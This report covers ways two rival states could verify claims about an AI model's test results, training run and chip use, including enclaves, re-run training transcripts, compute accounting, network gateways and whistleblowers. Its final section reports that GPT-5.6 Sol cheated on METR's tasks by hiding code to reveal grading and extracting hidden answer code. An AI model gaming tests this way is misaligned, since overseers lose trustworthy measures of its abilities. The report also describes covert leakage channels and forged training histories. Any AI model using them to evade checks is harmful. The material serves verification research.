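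A more basic problem for T is that the proof hides M but not the questions, which A has to know to produce the proof. B could wait to reveal them until A had committed to M's weights, so that A could not train M on them. But A would then have a set of dangerous questions, and B could never use them again. Other forms of encryption would let A compute on questions it could not read, but the proofs would be even slower. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore better suited to tests whose questions can be public.

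There is also a theoretical limit for checks that depend on an outside answer, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proved that no general method can keep the secret in all such checks, however much time B spends.

Their argument resembles the following case, in which A tells B that it knows a molecule that passes 50 laboratory tests, but wants to keep the structure secret. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, pretend it had passed, and send B exactly the messages an honest A would send. B can catch the cheat only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. The proof treats the test outcomes as random, so it does not show that every real check of this kind must reveal the secret.

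If a fixed program marks M's answers against a key, T is an ordinary calculation and the limit does not apply. The limit could apply if a biologist had to judge the answers, or if a laboratory had to try out a procedure that M had written. Chiesa and colleagues offer a way around the limit. The biologist would sign each mark, and A would prove that the signed marks add up to a score below the threshold. B would learn only the result, but the biologist would see M's answers, and both states would have to trust the biologist.

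### When the tested state owns the machine

The main objection to enclaves is that they were designed to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company, not states from each other. According to *Double Blind Evals*, this protection works unless the cloud company colludes with the chip's manufacturer. Most businesses can reasonably assume that it won't. But if A is the United States, the developer, the data centre and Nvidia may all be under American law. China, as state B, might suspect that Washington had obtained the keys and could sign a false "pass". If A is China and uses American chips, it might fear instead that the chips have a hidden way of sending M's weights to Washington.

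A also has the machine and can open it. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the enclaves in the H100's generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves. A successful attack might let A read B's questions or, if it exposed the signing key, forge the result. A forged "pass" could be worse for B than no test, because B would take fewer precautions.

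Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on enclaves from several manufacturers. This makes forgery harder but theft easier. Suppose there are three enclaves, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each one. To forge the result, the attacker has to break all three, which has a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of happening. To steal the weights or the questions, the attacker has to break at least one, which has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of happening.

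Harack and colleagues propose moving the test to a neutral data centre, ideally in a country not closely aligned with either state, so that A would never be alone with the machine. Nothing would enter or leave unless both states agreed. Cameras, infrared detectors and microphones would watch for tampering without recording what the chips were computing. If someone attacked the site, either state could erase or destroy everything in its memory. The building might have no outside connection, in which case couriers would bring the encrypted files and the keys separately. Because the verdict contains so little information, one suggestion is to announce it with a flag visible from far outside.

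A could protect M in transit by encrypting the weights with two keys, one from each state, so that neither state could open a stolen copy alone. A stricter version encrypts the weights as soon as training ends and gives A B's key only after M has passed. A could not use M before the test, which would serve the treaty's purpose. But B could also delay a model that had cost A a fortune, and Harack and colleagues consider such delays a useful form of pressure. Rival states would probably refuse this version, at least at first.

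No neutral data centre of this kind is known to exist. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but they write that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. They believe no civilian AI data centre can now withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces, and joint monitoring adds sensors that could leak information. They regard the feasibility of such a site as one of the central questions for AI verification. A site used only for testing would be easier to secure than one for everyday AI work, because it needs only a few racks of equipment and can stay offline.

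A neutral site makes physical attacks much harder, but the states could still distrust the chip's manufacturer. In a sealed building, a chip with a hidden flaw could hardly send M's weights out, but it might still falsify the result. To check for this, the two states could run T on both American and Chinese chips and compare the scores. Using two kinds of chip would be less dangerous there than elsewhere, since a broken enclave would expose M only to someone already inside the building.

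New hardware could address suspicion of the manufacturer more directly. An inspector cannot fully examine an advanced AI chip without destroying it, but Harack and colleagues suggest that both states could oversee the production of simpler devices in older factories. These devices could not run M, but they could control what goes in and out of the machine that does, and they might be ready within months. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar idea, a processor that would sit beside each AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such a processor could use openly published security designs and would be easier to protect than security features spread across the whole chip. But it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published measurements of how much it would slow the chip.

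*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also argues that treaty hardware can be vulnerable to break-ins, as long as the other side would notice one. Seals in nuclear inspections are held to a similar standard. Detecting a break-in would work well against a forged result, because B could discard the "pass" and demand another test, but it would not help much against theft of B's questions, because B could not take them back after A had read them.

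By one estimate, developing new functions inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Testing finished models would require only a few machines, so a treaty could avoid most of the second delay.

Resident inspectors could start sooner. B's inspectors would examine the machine in A's data centre, seal it and watch it while the test ran. They would not have to read anything secret, because their job would be to make sure nobody opened the cabinet. But they could not detect a flaw inside the chip, and A might worry that they would bring in hidden recording equipment.

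Harack and colleagues also consider letting human assessors see the secrets when no program can settle a dispute. These assessors might have to agree not to work for any state or major AI company for several years, or even to spend years in isolation. Harack and colleagues concede that the extreme version is unworkable in most cases. Programs have an advantage because, as Harack points out, engineers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the task requires, while a person who has seen a secret remembers it.

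Harack thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough to start with for commercial models of low or medium sensitivity. NIST, the American standards agency, is already working with OpenMined on tests that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's data, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The United States and China could start similarly, by testing older commercial models with questions that would do little harm if they leaked. Their engineers could then try to break the system before either government trusted it with a model like M.

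## How can a claim about a training run be checked?

State A's sample declaration also covers the training run behind model M, including its size, code and data. The two states can check these claims by repeating randomly chosen parts of the training in a place they both trust and comparing the results with A's records. Researchers have tried this only on models far smaller than M, and there is no public sign that any government has used it to check another's declaration.

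### The training transcript

The training transcript that Shavit proposed contains the data in the order the model saw them, the code and settings, and a series of snapshots of the weights. For M, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Before training, A sends B fingerprints of the code, the settings and the ordered data. The settings include the random number that determines M's starting weights.
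2. During training, A saves a snapshot about every 13 minutes, which divides the 90 days into 10,000 stretches. A sends B the fingerprint of each snapshot straight away.
3. After training, the two states draw some of the stretches at random.
4. A takes the opening snapshot, data and code for each of these stretches to a neutral data centre. Computers there check the files against the fingerprints, repeat the training and compare the outcome with A's closing snapshot.
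5. The site announces only whether every stretch matched.

B should also compare the fingerprints with each other to confirm that each stretch starts from the snapshot where the previous one ended, and that the last snapshot is the file used in the biological-weapons test. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that without this check, a trainer could submit the records of one run and the model from another.

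Checking a claim by repeating the entire training run would take as much computing power as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, note that a government that routinely audited this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

### How much must the states re-run?

Suppose A misreported a share *f* of the stretches and the site re-runs *k* of them. As with any random check of committed records, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If *f* is 1% and *k* is 300, this is

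1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Re-running 300 of the 10,000 stretches takes 3% of the original computation. The cost rises quickly if B wants to catch smaller lies:

| False stretches out of 10,000 | Stretches to re-run for a 95% chance of catching one | Share of the original computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 300 | 3% |
| 10 | about 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

Re-running even 3% of M's training would take a lot of computation for a neutral site. The full run took 9 million chip-days, so the site would need 3,000 similar chips for 90 days. A single 72-chip rack, which is probably enough to test M, would take about ten years. Scher and Thiergart called computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and re-running training requires far more of it than testing does.

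Shorter stretches would reduce the work. If A saved a snapshot every 78 seconds, there would be 100,000 stretches, and re-running 300 of them would take 0.3% of the original computation. But if M has a trillion weights, each snapshot takes up at least two terabytes, so A would need to store at least 200 petabytes instead of 20. Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which A repeats a chosen long stretch on its own machines, saving snapshots more often, and B then picks from the shorter stretches.

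The formula assumes that A cannot predict which stretches the site will re-run. The two states could ensure this by combining secret random numbers after A has committed to its records. If they announced the choices during training, A could keep count, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that once all 300 had been announced, A could fake the rest of the run without risk. One remedy is to give every stretch an independent 3% chance of selection, so that A never knows whether more checks are coming.

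The formula also slightly understates the chance of catching A, because it treats the draws as independent when the site would not pick the same stretch twice. The figures in the table allow for this.

The assumption most likely to fail is that re-running a false stretch always exposes it. Nguyen and colleagues trained three kinds of small network, with at most 500,000 weights, and simulated cheats who skipped the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the training and invented the missing records. A verifier then re-ran ten stretches of each run. According to the formula, at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of the cheats, respectively, should have passed, but 31–49%, 2–4% and 0% actually did.

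The worst result was for an image-recognition network, where 22 of the 45 runs that were missing 10% of the training passed. In 21 of these, all ten draws missed the fake part. In the other run, the verifier re-ran a stretch that was only partly fake, and the mismatch was too small to count as cheating.

Sampling therefore limits how much of a run A can fake, but it cannot rule out a single false stretch, which has only a 3% chance of being among the 300 sampled. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word. In one of M's 13-minute stretches, a model with a trillion weights could therefore process about five billion tokens, enough for A to include a large library of forbidden text.

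### Invented histories

A might also invent a training history that passes the check when the site re-runs it. In the simplest example, A claims that M's finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place.

The practice of re-running parts of a training run comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, which was about proving ownership of a model. A thief who had copied the weights would not know how they were trained. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little computation. In some attacks, the forger picks starting weights that are presented as random but are already close to the finished model. In others, the forger makes up training examples that push the weights in the desired direction.

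A state that trained a model is a more dangerous opponent than someone who steals one, because the state knows the real training history and might spend more on faking a different one than the original training cost. Choi and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a proof-of-training-data. The declared data must produce the declared weights, and the trainer must be unable to find different data that produce the same weights.

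To meet the second condition, they calculate the run's random number from fingerprints of the data. This number fixes both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. If A changed a single character, the whole order would change. A also couldn't make up examples to push the weights in a particular direction, because it would have to choose the examples before knowing what the weights would be when the model reached them.

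The first condition can be tested because a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. The site can therefore take a snapshot of the model and test whether it shows this advantage on data from the stretch of training just before it. Checking 1% of the data in every stretch this way, along with the data order, takes about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

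Choi and colleagues tried several attacks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens:

| What the dishonest trainer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two runs | The weights jump suddenly, and the model has no memory of earlier data |
| Invents snapshots that blend gradually into the final model | The snapshots do not remember the data they supposedly come from |
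| Leaves out some of the declared data | Too much of the declared data looks new to the model |
| Adds secret data | The weights change more than expected, and a re-run gives a different result |

The last attack matters most for a treaty, because secret data could give M a forbidden skill. The memory test could not detect it, since the verifier did not know which data to test. Re-running the stretch did detect it, even when the trainer had added only 5% extra data, taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could add a modest amount of data to a few stretches without being noticed. They also could not detect small changes that plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

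The memory effect also appeared in published snapshots of other models with up to a billion weights, and it was stronger in the larger models. It seemed weaker near the end of training, when A might be most tempted to slip in secret data.

Reinforcement learning leaves a bigger gap. The model produces its training data during training, so A cannot commit to the data in advance. The site could still re-run those stretches of training from A's records, but the defence against made-up examples would not work. In the sample declaration, this gap could affect almost a fifth of M's training.

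None of these methods has been proven to stop every attack. Shavit sees one advantage for B: A has to commit to its transcript before it knows how B will test it. B could keep some details of its testing secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. But A would want to inspect any program that reads its data, so B could probably hide only which tests it would choose, not how they work.

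### Why honest re-runs can disagree

Even if A is completely honest, a re-run may not give exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, then

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order may depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Different types of chip also divide the work differently. Each training step builds on the one before, so tiny differences in the results grow.

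Baker and colleagues list other causes of a mismatch, including deliberate randomness in the program, different rounding rules and hardware faults. Memory faults are rare, at up to about 30 per billion hours of device operation, but M's run took over 200 million chip-hours. At that rate, there would be about six faults. B should therefore investigate an isolated mismatch before accusing A of cheating.

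One solution is to remove the variation. For models already in use, Baker and colleagues would record the random numbers, process the same questions together, and use whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. They think this makes exact repetition feasible. Training is harder to repeat exactly, but Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic machines, which do the same calculation in the same way every time. On most AI chips, a fixed order slows the work.

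The alternative is to accept small differences between the re-run's final weights and the declared ones. Nguyen and colleagues measure the distance between the two and divide it by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. The result should be close to 0 for an honest stretch, and it is 1 if the trainer skipped the stretch and submitted the same snapshot as its start and end. The limit has to lie between these values, and they set it at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest training. For the image network, whose calculations were not exactly repeatable, the limit varied from 0.05 to 0.84 between verifiers, and a limit of 0.84 would let a trainer pass with weights far from those of the re-run.

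*OVIG* (2026) narrows the problem by repeating stretches of the training run on a different device, keeping everything else the same, including the random numbers and the order of the data. Any remaining difference should come from the hardware or from cheating. DiFR is a similar test for models in use. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the same answer with the same random numbers, and measures how far the reported answer departs from what the copy would have produced. Amodo is building a pilot that combines DiFR with devices that record network traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

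For a treaty, exact repetition is worth some loss of speed, because a tolerance for honest errors also gives A room to make small, deliberate changes. Exact repetition would work best if the neutral site used the same type of chip as A. If B insisted on a second check using its own chips, the two states would need a tolerance for that check.

### Lighter records and mathematical proofs

Liu and Sharma try to reduce the resources needed for the records themselves. After each training step, their system multiplies the model's weights by fixed tables of numbers and takes a fingerprint of the much smaller result. A cheat who wanted to change the weights without changing this result would have to alter many of them at once, so an occasional replay would be more likely to reveal the change. On a model with two billion weights, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more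 memory. The same slowdown would lengthen M's run by up to 17 days.

A verifier can also ask whether a particular piece of data was used in training. But the current system relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable among scientists, but B could not make it about a state.

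A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a neutral site, but A would have to prove every training step, including how each weight adjustment was calculated. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider this too much computation to be practical for large language models. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

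Liu and Sharma mention a faster system that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a step for a trillion-weight model would take about a day. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) saves time by covering only a late stage of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. Its proofs take about 17 to 31 seconds per step.

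Liang and colleagues produced a proof for a model with 13 billion weights by leaving out the training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show how the model was trained, so it cannot replace a transcript. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks proofs of training among the least mature of the tools a treaty would need most.

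### What a match proves

If the sampled stretches match and the chain of fingerprints is complete, B has good evidence that almost all of M's training used the declared code and data. B can also calculate the number of operations from the transcript and see what share was reinforcement learning. But B learns nothing about whether A did another training run elsewhere, which is a question for compute accounting.

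A match also does not show that the code actually trained the model. Baker and colleagues describe a program that reads finished weights hidden in the "training data" and copies them into the model. The neutral site would get the same result by rerunning it. To prevent this, A could be required to divide its code into standard parts: one that runs the model and measures its errors, one that calculates how to reduce them, and a short one that updates the weights. The site could replace the second part with its own version and check whether the result stayed the same. The part that runs the model would still need a careful search for hidden tricks.

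Re-running a stretch of training shows that M trained on certain files, but the fingerprints do not reveal whether those files contained harmful material, such as recipes for nerve agents.

### Searching data that B may not read

Both states could approve a program that searches A's data inside the neutral data centre and reports only whether it found anything forbidden. The simplest version would compare fingerprints of A's files with fingerprints of banned texts that B supplies, but it would catch only exact copies.

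Baker and colleagues suggest several broader checks. The program could count how often different words and symbols appear, which might expose genetic sequences disguised as ordinary text. It could also use an existing language model to flag passages in A's data to which the model assigns an unusually low probability. For a random sample, A could show where each item came from, such as a public collection or a program that generated it. This would not be conclusive, since A might have planted material in the public collection earlier.

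The most flexible option is to have an AI model read the training data and look for forbidden content. Reading takes far less computation than training. If M has a trillion weights, it could have been trained on about 50 trillion tokens. A model with 10 billion weights could read all of them using about 0.3% of the operations that M's training took, so the site wouldn't have to rely on a sample. The site could then find a forbidden library hidden in a single stretch of the data, provided that A had declared the data truthfully.

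False alarms would be a problem at this scale. Fifty trillion tokens is about 50 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the inspecting model wrongly flagged one in a million, someone would have to examine 50,000 documents, and A would not want B's officials to read them. A larger model could reread the flagged documents and clear most of them, and the states would need to agree on a procedure for the rest.

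A could also try to fool the inspecting model, for example by writing dangerous instructions in a code that M learns to read elsewhere in its training. B would have to keep the inspecting model secret, because A could otherwise practise against it. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data securely and searching it again when better methods exist. This might make A hesitate to hide something that today's methods would miss, but M could be in use for years before B found it.

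## How would other states know that nothing was left out?

State A's declaration about model M could be entirely true while A trains a second model it never mentions. To rule this out, state B has to find out what all of A's known AI chips were used for and whether A has chips B doesn't know about. The equipment proposed for monitoring known chips is still mostly at the design or pilot stage. Finding unknown chips depends largely on keeping track of where chips go and on people willing to reveal what they know.

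### Balancing the books

Compute accounting compares what a set of chips could have done with everything their owner says they did. Running at 40% of their peak for a year, A's 100,000 chips can do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁷ useful operations.

A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8% of that, so B's accounts have to be more accurate than 8%.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to draw up the accounts. The simplest is to count time. B records how many hours the chips were active and works out how many of them the declared work explains:

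hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency).

Training model M took 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40% efficiency, the training would use about 216 million chip-hours, which is all that 100,000 chips can provide in 90 days.

But B has only A's word for the 40%. If A's engineers had secretly reached 45%, M would have needed only 80 days, leaving the chips free for the other ten days. Over a year, the same deception would give A about 1.6 × 10²⁶ spare operations, more than enough for the hidden run. B could protect itself by assuming 50%, which good training runs already reach, but then an honest A that managed only 40% could not explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could help A reach the assumed efficiency, but rivals may not want to share that expertise.

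The second way is to measure electricity. B estimates how many operations the chips did by multiplying the energy they used by the number of operations they can do per unit of energy. The number per unit of energy depends on the type of calculation, how often the chip fetches data from memory, how fast it runs and how hot it is. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, the chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

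Power readings also don't show whether chips are doing new work or repeating earlier work. During training, the chips first calculate the model's output and then work backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The backward step reuses results from the first step, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the chips often discard some and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart describe a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration is honest, but B could not tell from the power readings alone whether the extra operations were repetition or a second run.

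At the same ratio, A's chips would have performed 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations while training M, leaving about 1.6 × 10²⁶ unexplained. Over a full year the difference would be 6.3 × 10²⁶, enough to hide six training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. B could measure how many operations M's code repeats when the neutral data centre re-runs parts of the training. The treaty could cap this repetition, but banning it completely would make training much less efficient. Running a finished model normally involves no such repetition, so its operations are easier to account for.

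The third way is to look for patterns in the chips' power use and network traffic. An inspector reads the code of an approved job and records both while it runs. After that, the inspector checks only the meters, and asks to read the code again if the readings change. Scher and Thiergart doubt that meters would be enough without this recording for comparison, because a state could accept 20% slower training to disguise it as something else.

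B may not have to account for every chip this closely. Scher and Thiergart also propose dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the far larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. However, the speed limits would hamper permitted work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication between chips could get around them.

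Some of A's chips may be running non-AI jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest moving these jobs to ordinary processors where possible. They would also be suspicious of some explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations.

### Devices that B could believe

All these accounts need measurements that A cannot falsify. One source is the network tap, which records a random sample of the data passing between chips, servers or racks. A program then checks whether the traffic fits the declared work. Taps close to the chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues note that installing them would mean redesigning advanced connection hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. Taps further away would reveal less. If A encrypts the traffic, taps are useful only if A shares the keys, which could make M easier to steal.

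Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but B would then have to subtract the power used for cooling and other equipment. To keep errors small, B might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors across the industry.

A would worry that B's sensors were spying devices. Baker and colleagues propose that both states use the same simple, published designs and that A be allowed to take apart a random sample. The sensors would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site with A's staff present.

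Aarne and Petrie propose putting processors called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees beside AI chips. These processors could restrict a chip's work as well as monitor it, and a sealed case around both would disable the chip in response to tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Aarne and Petrie consider how rivals could trust such a device. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a hidden flaw harder to introduce. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could build its own monitoring processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The case could have two layers, one made by each side.

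Inspectors would also need to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in a thousand. If inspectors always recognised a doctored device, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one out of 1,000 doctored devices. A would need about 8,000 doctored devices to do 10²⁶ hidden operations in a year, so inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. But a single doctored device could be enough to smuggle a model's weights out of the protected system, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of catching it.

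### Recording everything that goes in and out

Cankaya and colleagues take a different approach in their June 2026 design. They put a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A could still run secret work inside, but would find it hard to get the results out unrecorded. The gateway would work as follows:

1. A cuts the chips off from the outside world except for the cables that run through the gateway.
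2. Data travels in small packets, each with a header that contains addresses and other technical details. A could hide messages in some of these details, so the gateway overwrites them. Some must be unpredictable for security, and for these each state's device commits to a random number before either reveals its own. The gateway combines the two numbers, so neither state controls the result.
3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
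4. A processor that B trusts takes fingerprints of the packets' contents and sends them to B through an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives A a copy of the light, so A can confirm that B receives only fingerprints.
5. A stores the contents. Later B picks some fingerprints, and A takes the matching data to a neutral data centre, where computers repeat the work that supposedly produced them.

The same kind of splitter lets each state watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. The two states therefore do not have to trust the same processor in the gateway, which avoids having to prove that a complicated chip has no hidden flaw.

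The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. As with training, rounding differences mean that B has to tolerate a few mismatches in a re-run, and A could use this tolerance to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a trillion-weight model of two terabytes in under five days. This worst case assumes that every chip is generating answers and that A controls all of them. Making re-runs reproduce the answers exactly would close most of the leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite software that DeepSeek released in April 2026 that reportedly does this with little loss of speed.

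A could also fake hardware faults and encode a message in the points where answers break off. At normal fault rates, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, roughly one sentence. That is far too little to send a model, but over a few weeks it might be enough to describe a better training method that a secret model had discovered. To catch work whose results are this small, B would need taps or accounts inside the data centre as well.

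Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the whole design on hardware. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans headers at that speed, so the gap can probably be closed. Making sure the gateway is the only way out is harder, because a hidden radio, the power lines or even changes in heat could carry a signal.

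### The pilots

 

Amodo and Lucid Computing are trying parts of this equipment on real machines. Amodo is running a pilot on one rack of chips and developing traffic fingerprints, power analysis and ways to prove that a memory is empty. At Lucid's site, the government-funded team that attacks the equipment also has the final say over the test plan, which makes the results more credible. Amodo's account of both projects, from the summer of 2026, includes no results. Even if the methods work on a few racks, they may not work across 100,000 chips whose owner is trying to cheat.

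### Six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers. Each could in principle cover every check B has to make, so verification could still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it could expose an undeclared run | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a full record of their work | Features that can withstand a state, and perhaps new chips | Basic versions on sale, probably open to attack |
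| Network taps | Traffic does not fit the declared work | Taps, software to interpret the traffic, a neutral data centre | Designs and early pilots |
| Analog sensors | Chips use more time or power than the work explains | Better models of power use, tamper-proof cases, a neutral data centre | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports it | Safe contact with B, protection and rewards | Could start soon |
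| Staff interviews | Employees' accounts conflict | Access to staff and agreed questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | No cooperation from A | Already in use |

The first layer would give the most precise information, but replacing insecure chips could be very expensive. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid that expense because engineers can add them to existing machines.

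### People who know

A secret training run needs staff, any of whom could report it. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Suppose that 300 people know about A's hidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If A limits the secret to 20 people, the chance falls to 18%, and lower still if A chose them for loyalty.

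Whistleblowers need a way to talk to B that A cannot monitor. Baker and colleagues propose that B run a secure office near A's developer and that A regularly send employees there. Because everyone would go, a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. B's staff could show each visitor the relevant part of A's declaration and ask whether it matched what the visitor knew. An engineer who had never heard of a second model might still notice that the declaration left out a group of servers. The two states would agree on the questions beforehand so B could not use the visits to collect trade secrets.

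Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Scher points to the American financial regulator, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since an employee who exposes a state's secret programme risks much more than a job.

Interviews can expose even staff who intend to lie, because a group finds it hard to keep a false story consistent. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that the employee's government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though its presence would also discourage honesty. Lie detectors are too unreliable to establish whether an employee is lying, and Baker and colleagues advise against developing better ones because governments could abuse them.

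Intelligence agencies can work without A's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But B may be unable to show its evidence to other states without exposing a source, and states with weaker agencies would have to trust B's account.

Scher compared 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research and judged that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find secret projects. Nobody knows how often they would succeed, and they may become less effective if AI systems take over more of the research, because A will then need fewer people for a hidden run.

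### Data centres that B has never seen

Gateways and meters are useless at a site that B does not know about. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 8,000 H100-class chips for a year, or 32,000 for three months. Satellites may spot the cooling equipment of a large data centre, but A could build underground or inside an ordinary factory. A could also add a hidden room to a declared data centre, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking buildings against their plans during construction.

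Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking the chips. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and give each one a hard-to-fake ID. Suppose A has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 8,000 of them. If inspectors asked without warning to see 370 chips chosen at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

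Chips could also report their location. Several servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The method fails if A extracts the chip's signing key, because another machine could then answer in its place.

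Older chips are harder to trace. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and inspectors would have to find out where such chips went after sale. For new chips, Baker and colleagues consider a lock that slows a chip down unless it regularly receives a licence. A's own registered machines could issue the licences while B watched, so B would learn of every active chip without being able to switch any off.

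A could also spread a run over many small sites. Sixteen sites with 500 chips each would provide the 8,000 chips, and none would look unusual from above. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor sites with only hundreds of chips. Chip tracking and whistleblowers would still work, since the run would need just as many chips and probably more people.

### What B could still miss

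Even with perfect devices, B could not see small-scale work. A hidden training run takes thousands of chips, but about 25 H100s can hold a copy of a model with a trillion weights. Research can take even fewer chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find all clusters this small. But B could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code at A's declared sites, where A would be tempted to use its discoveries on a larger scale.

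The accounts also cover only the period since metering began. If A trained a dangerous model before the treaty and kept it secret, every later balance could still be correct. A could at most support the claim that it had made no undeclared run above a certain size since a certain date, which is weaker than the claim that it has no other dangerous model.

A's domestic records would also miss any work its developer did on chips rented in a country outside the treaty, and those records would still balance. To prevent this, every country with many AI chips would have to join, or the members would have to keep advanced chips out of the countries that refused.

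A margin of error that is safe today may not stay safe. If B's accounts are accurate to 5%, A could hide about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Once better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability, those hidden operations would achieve as much as 1.26 × 10²⁶ do today. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others can build the same thing, and do not expect it to keep a particular ability out of reach forever.

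## Does a verified test result show that a model is safe?

If every method described so far works, state B knows that its biological-weapons test, T, ran on model M's declared weights, that M scored below the limit, and that state A has no other large model. B still has to decide whether a low score on T means that M is safe. Enclaves, fingerprints and proofs do not help with this, because a sealed machine produces the same signature for a badly designed test as for a good one. In 2026, even skilled, honest testers struggled to establish what their own scores meant.

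### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses a model's successes and failures to estimate its "50% time horizon", which is how long a task would take a person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

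METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed how METR would check the answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
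|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can reliably measure |

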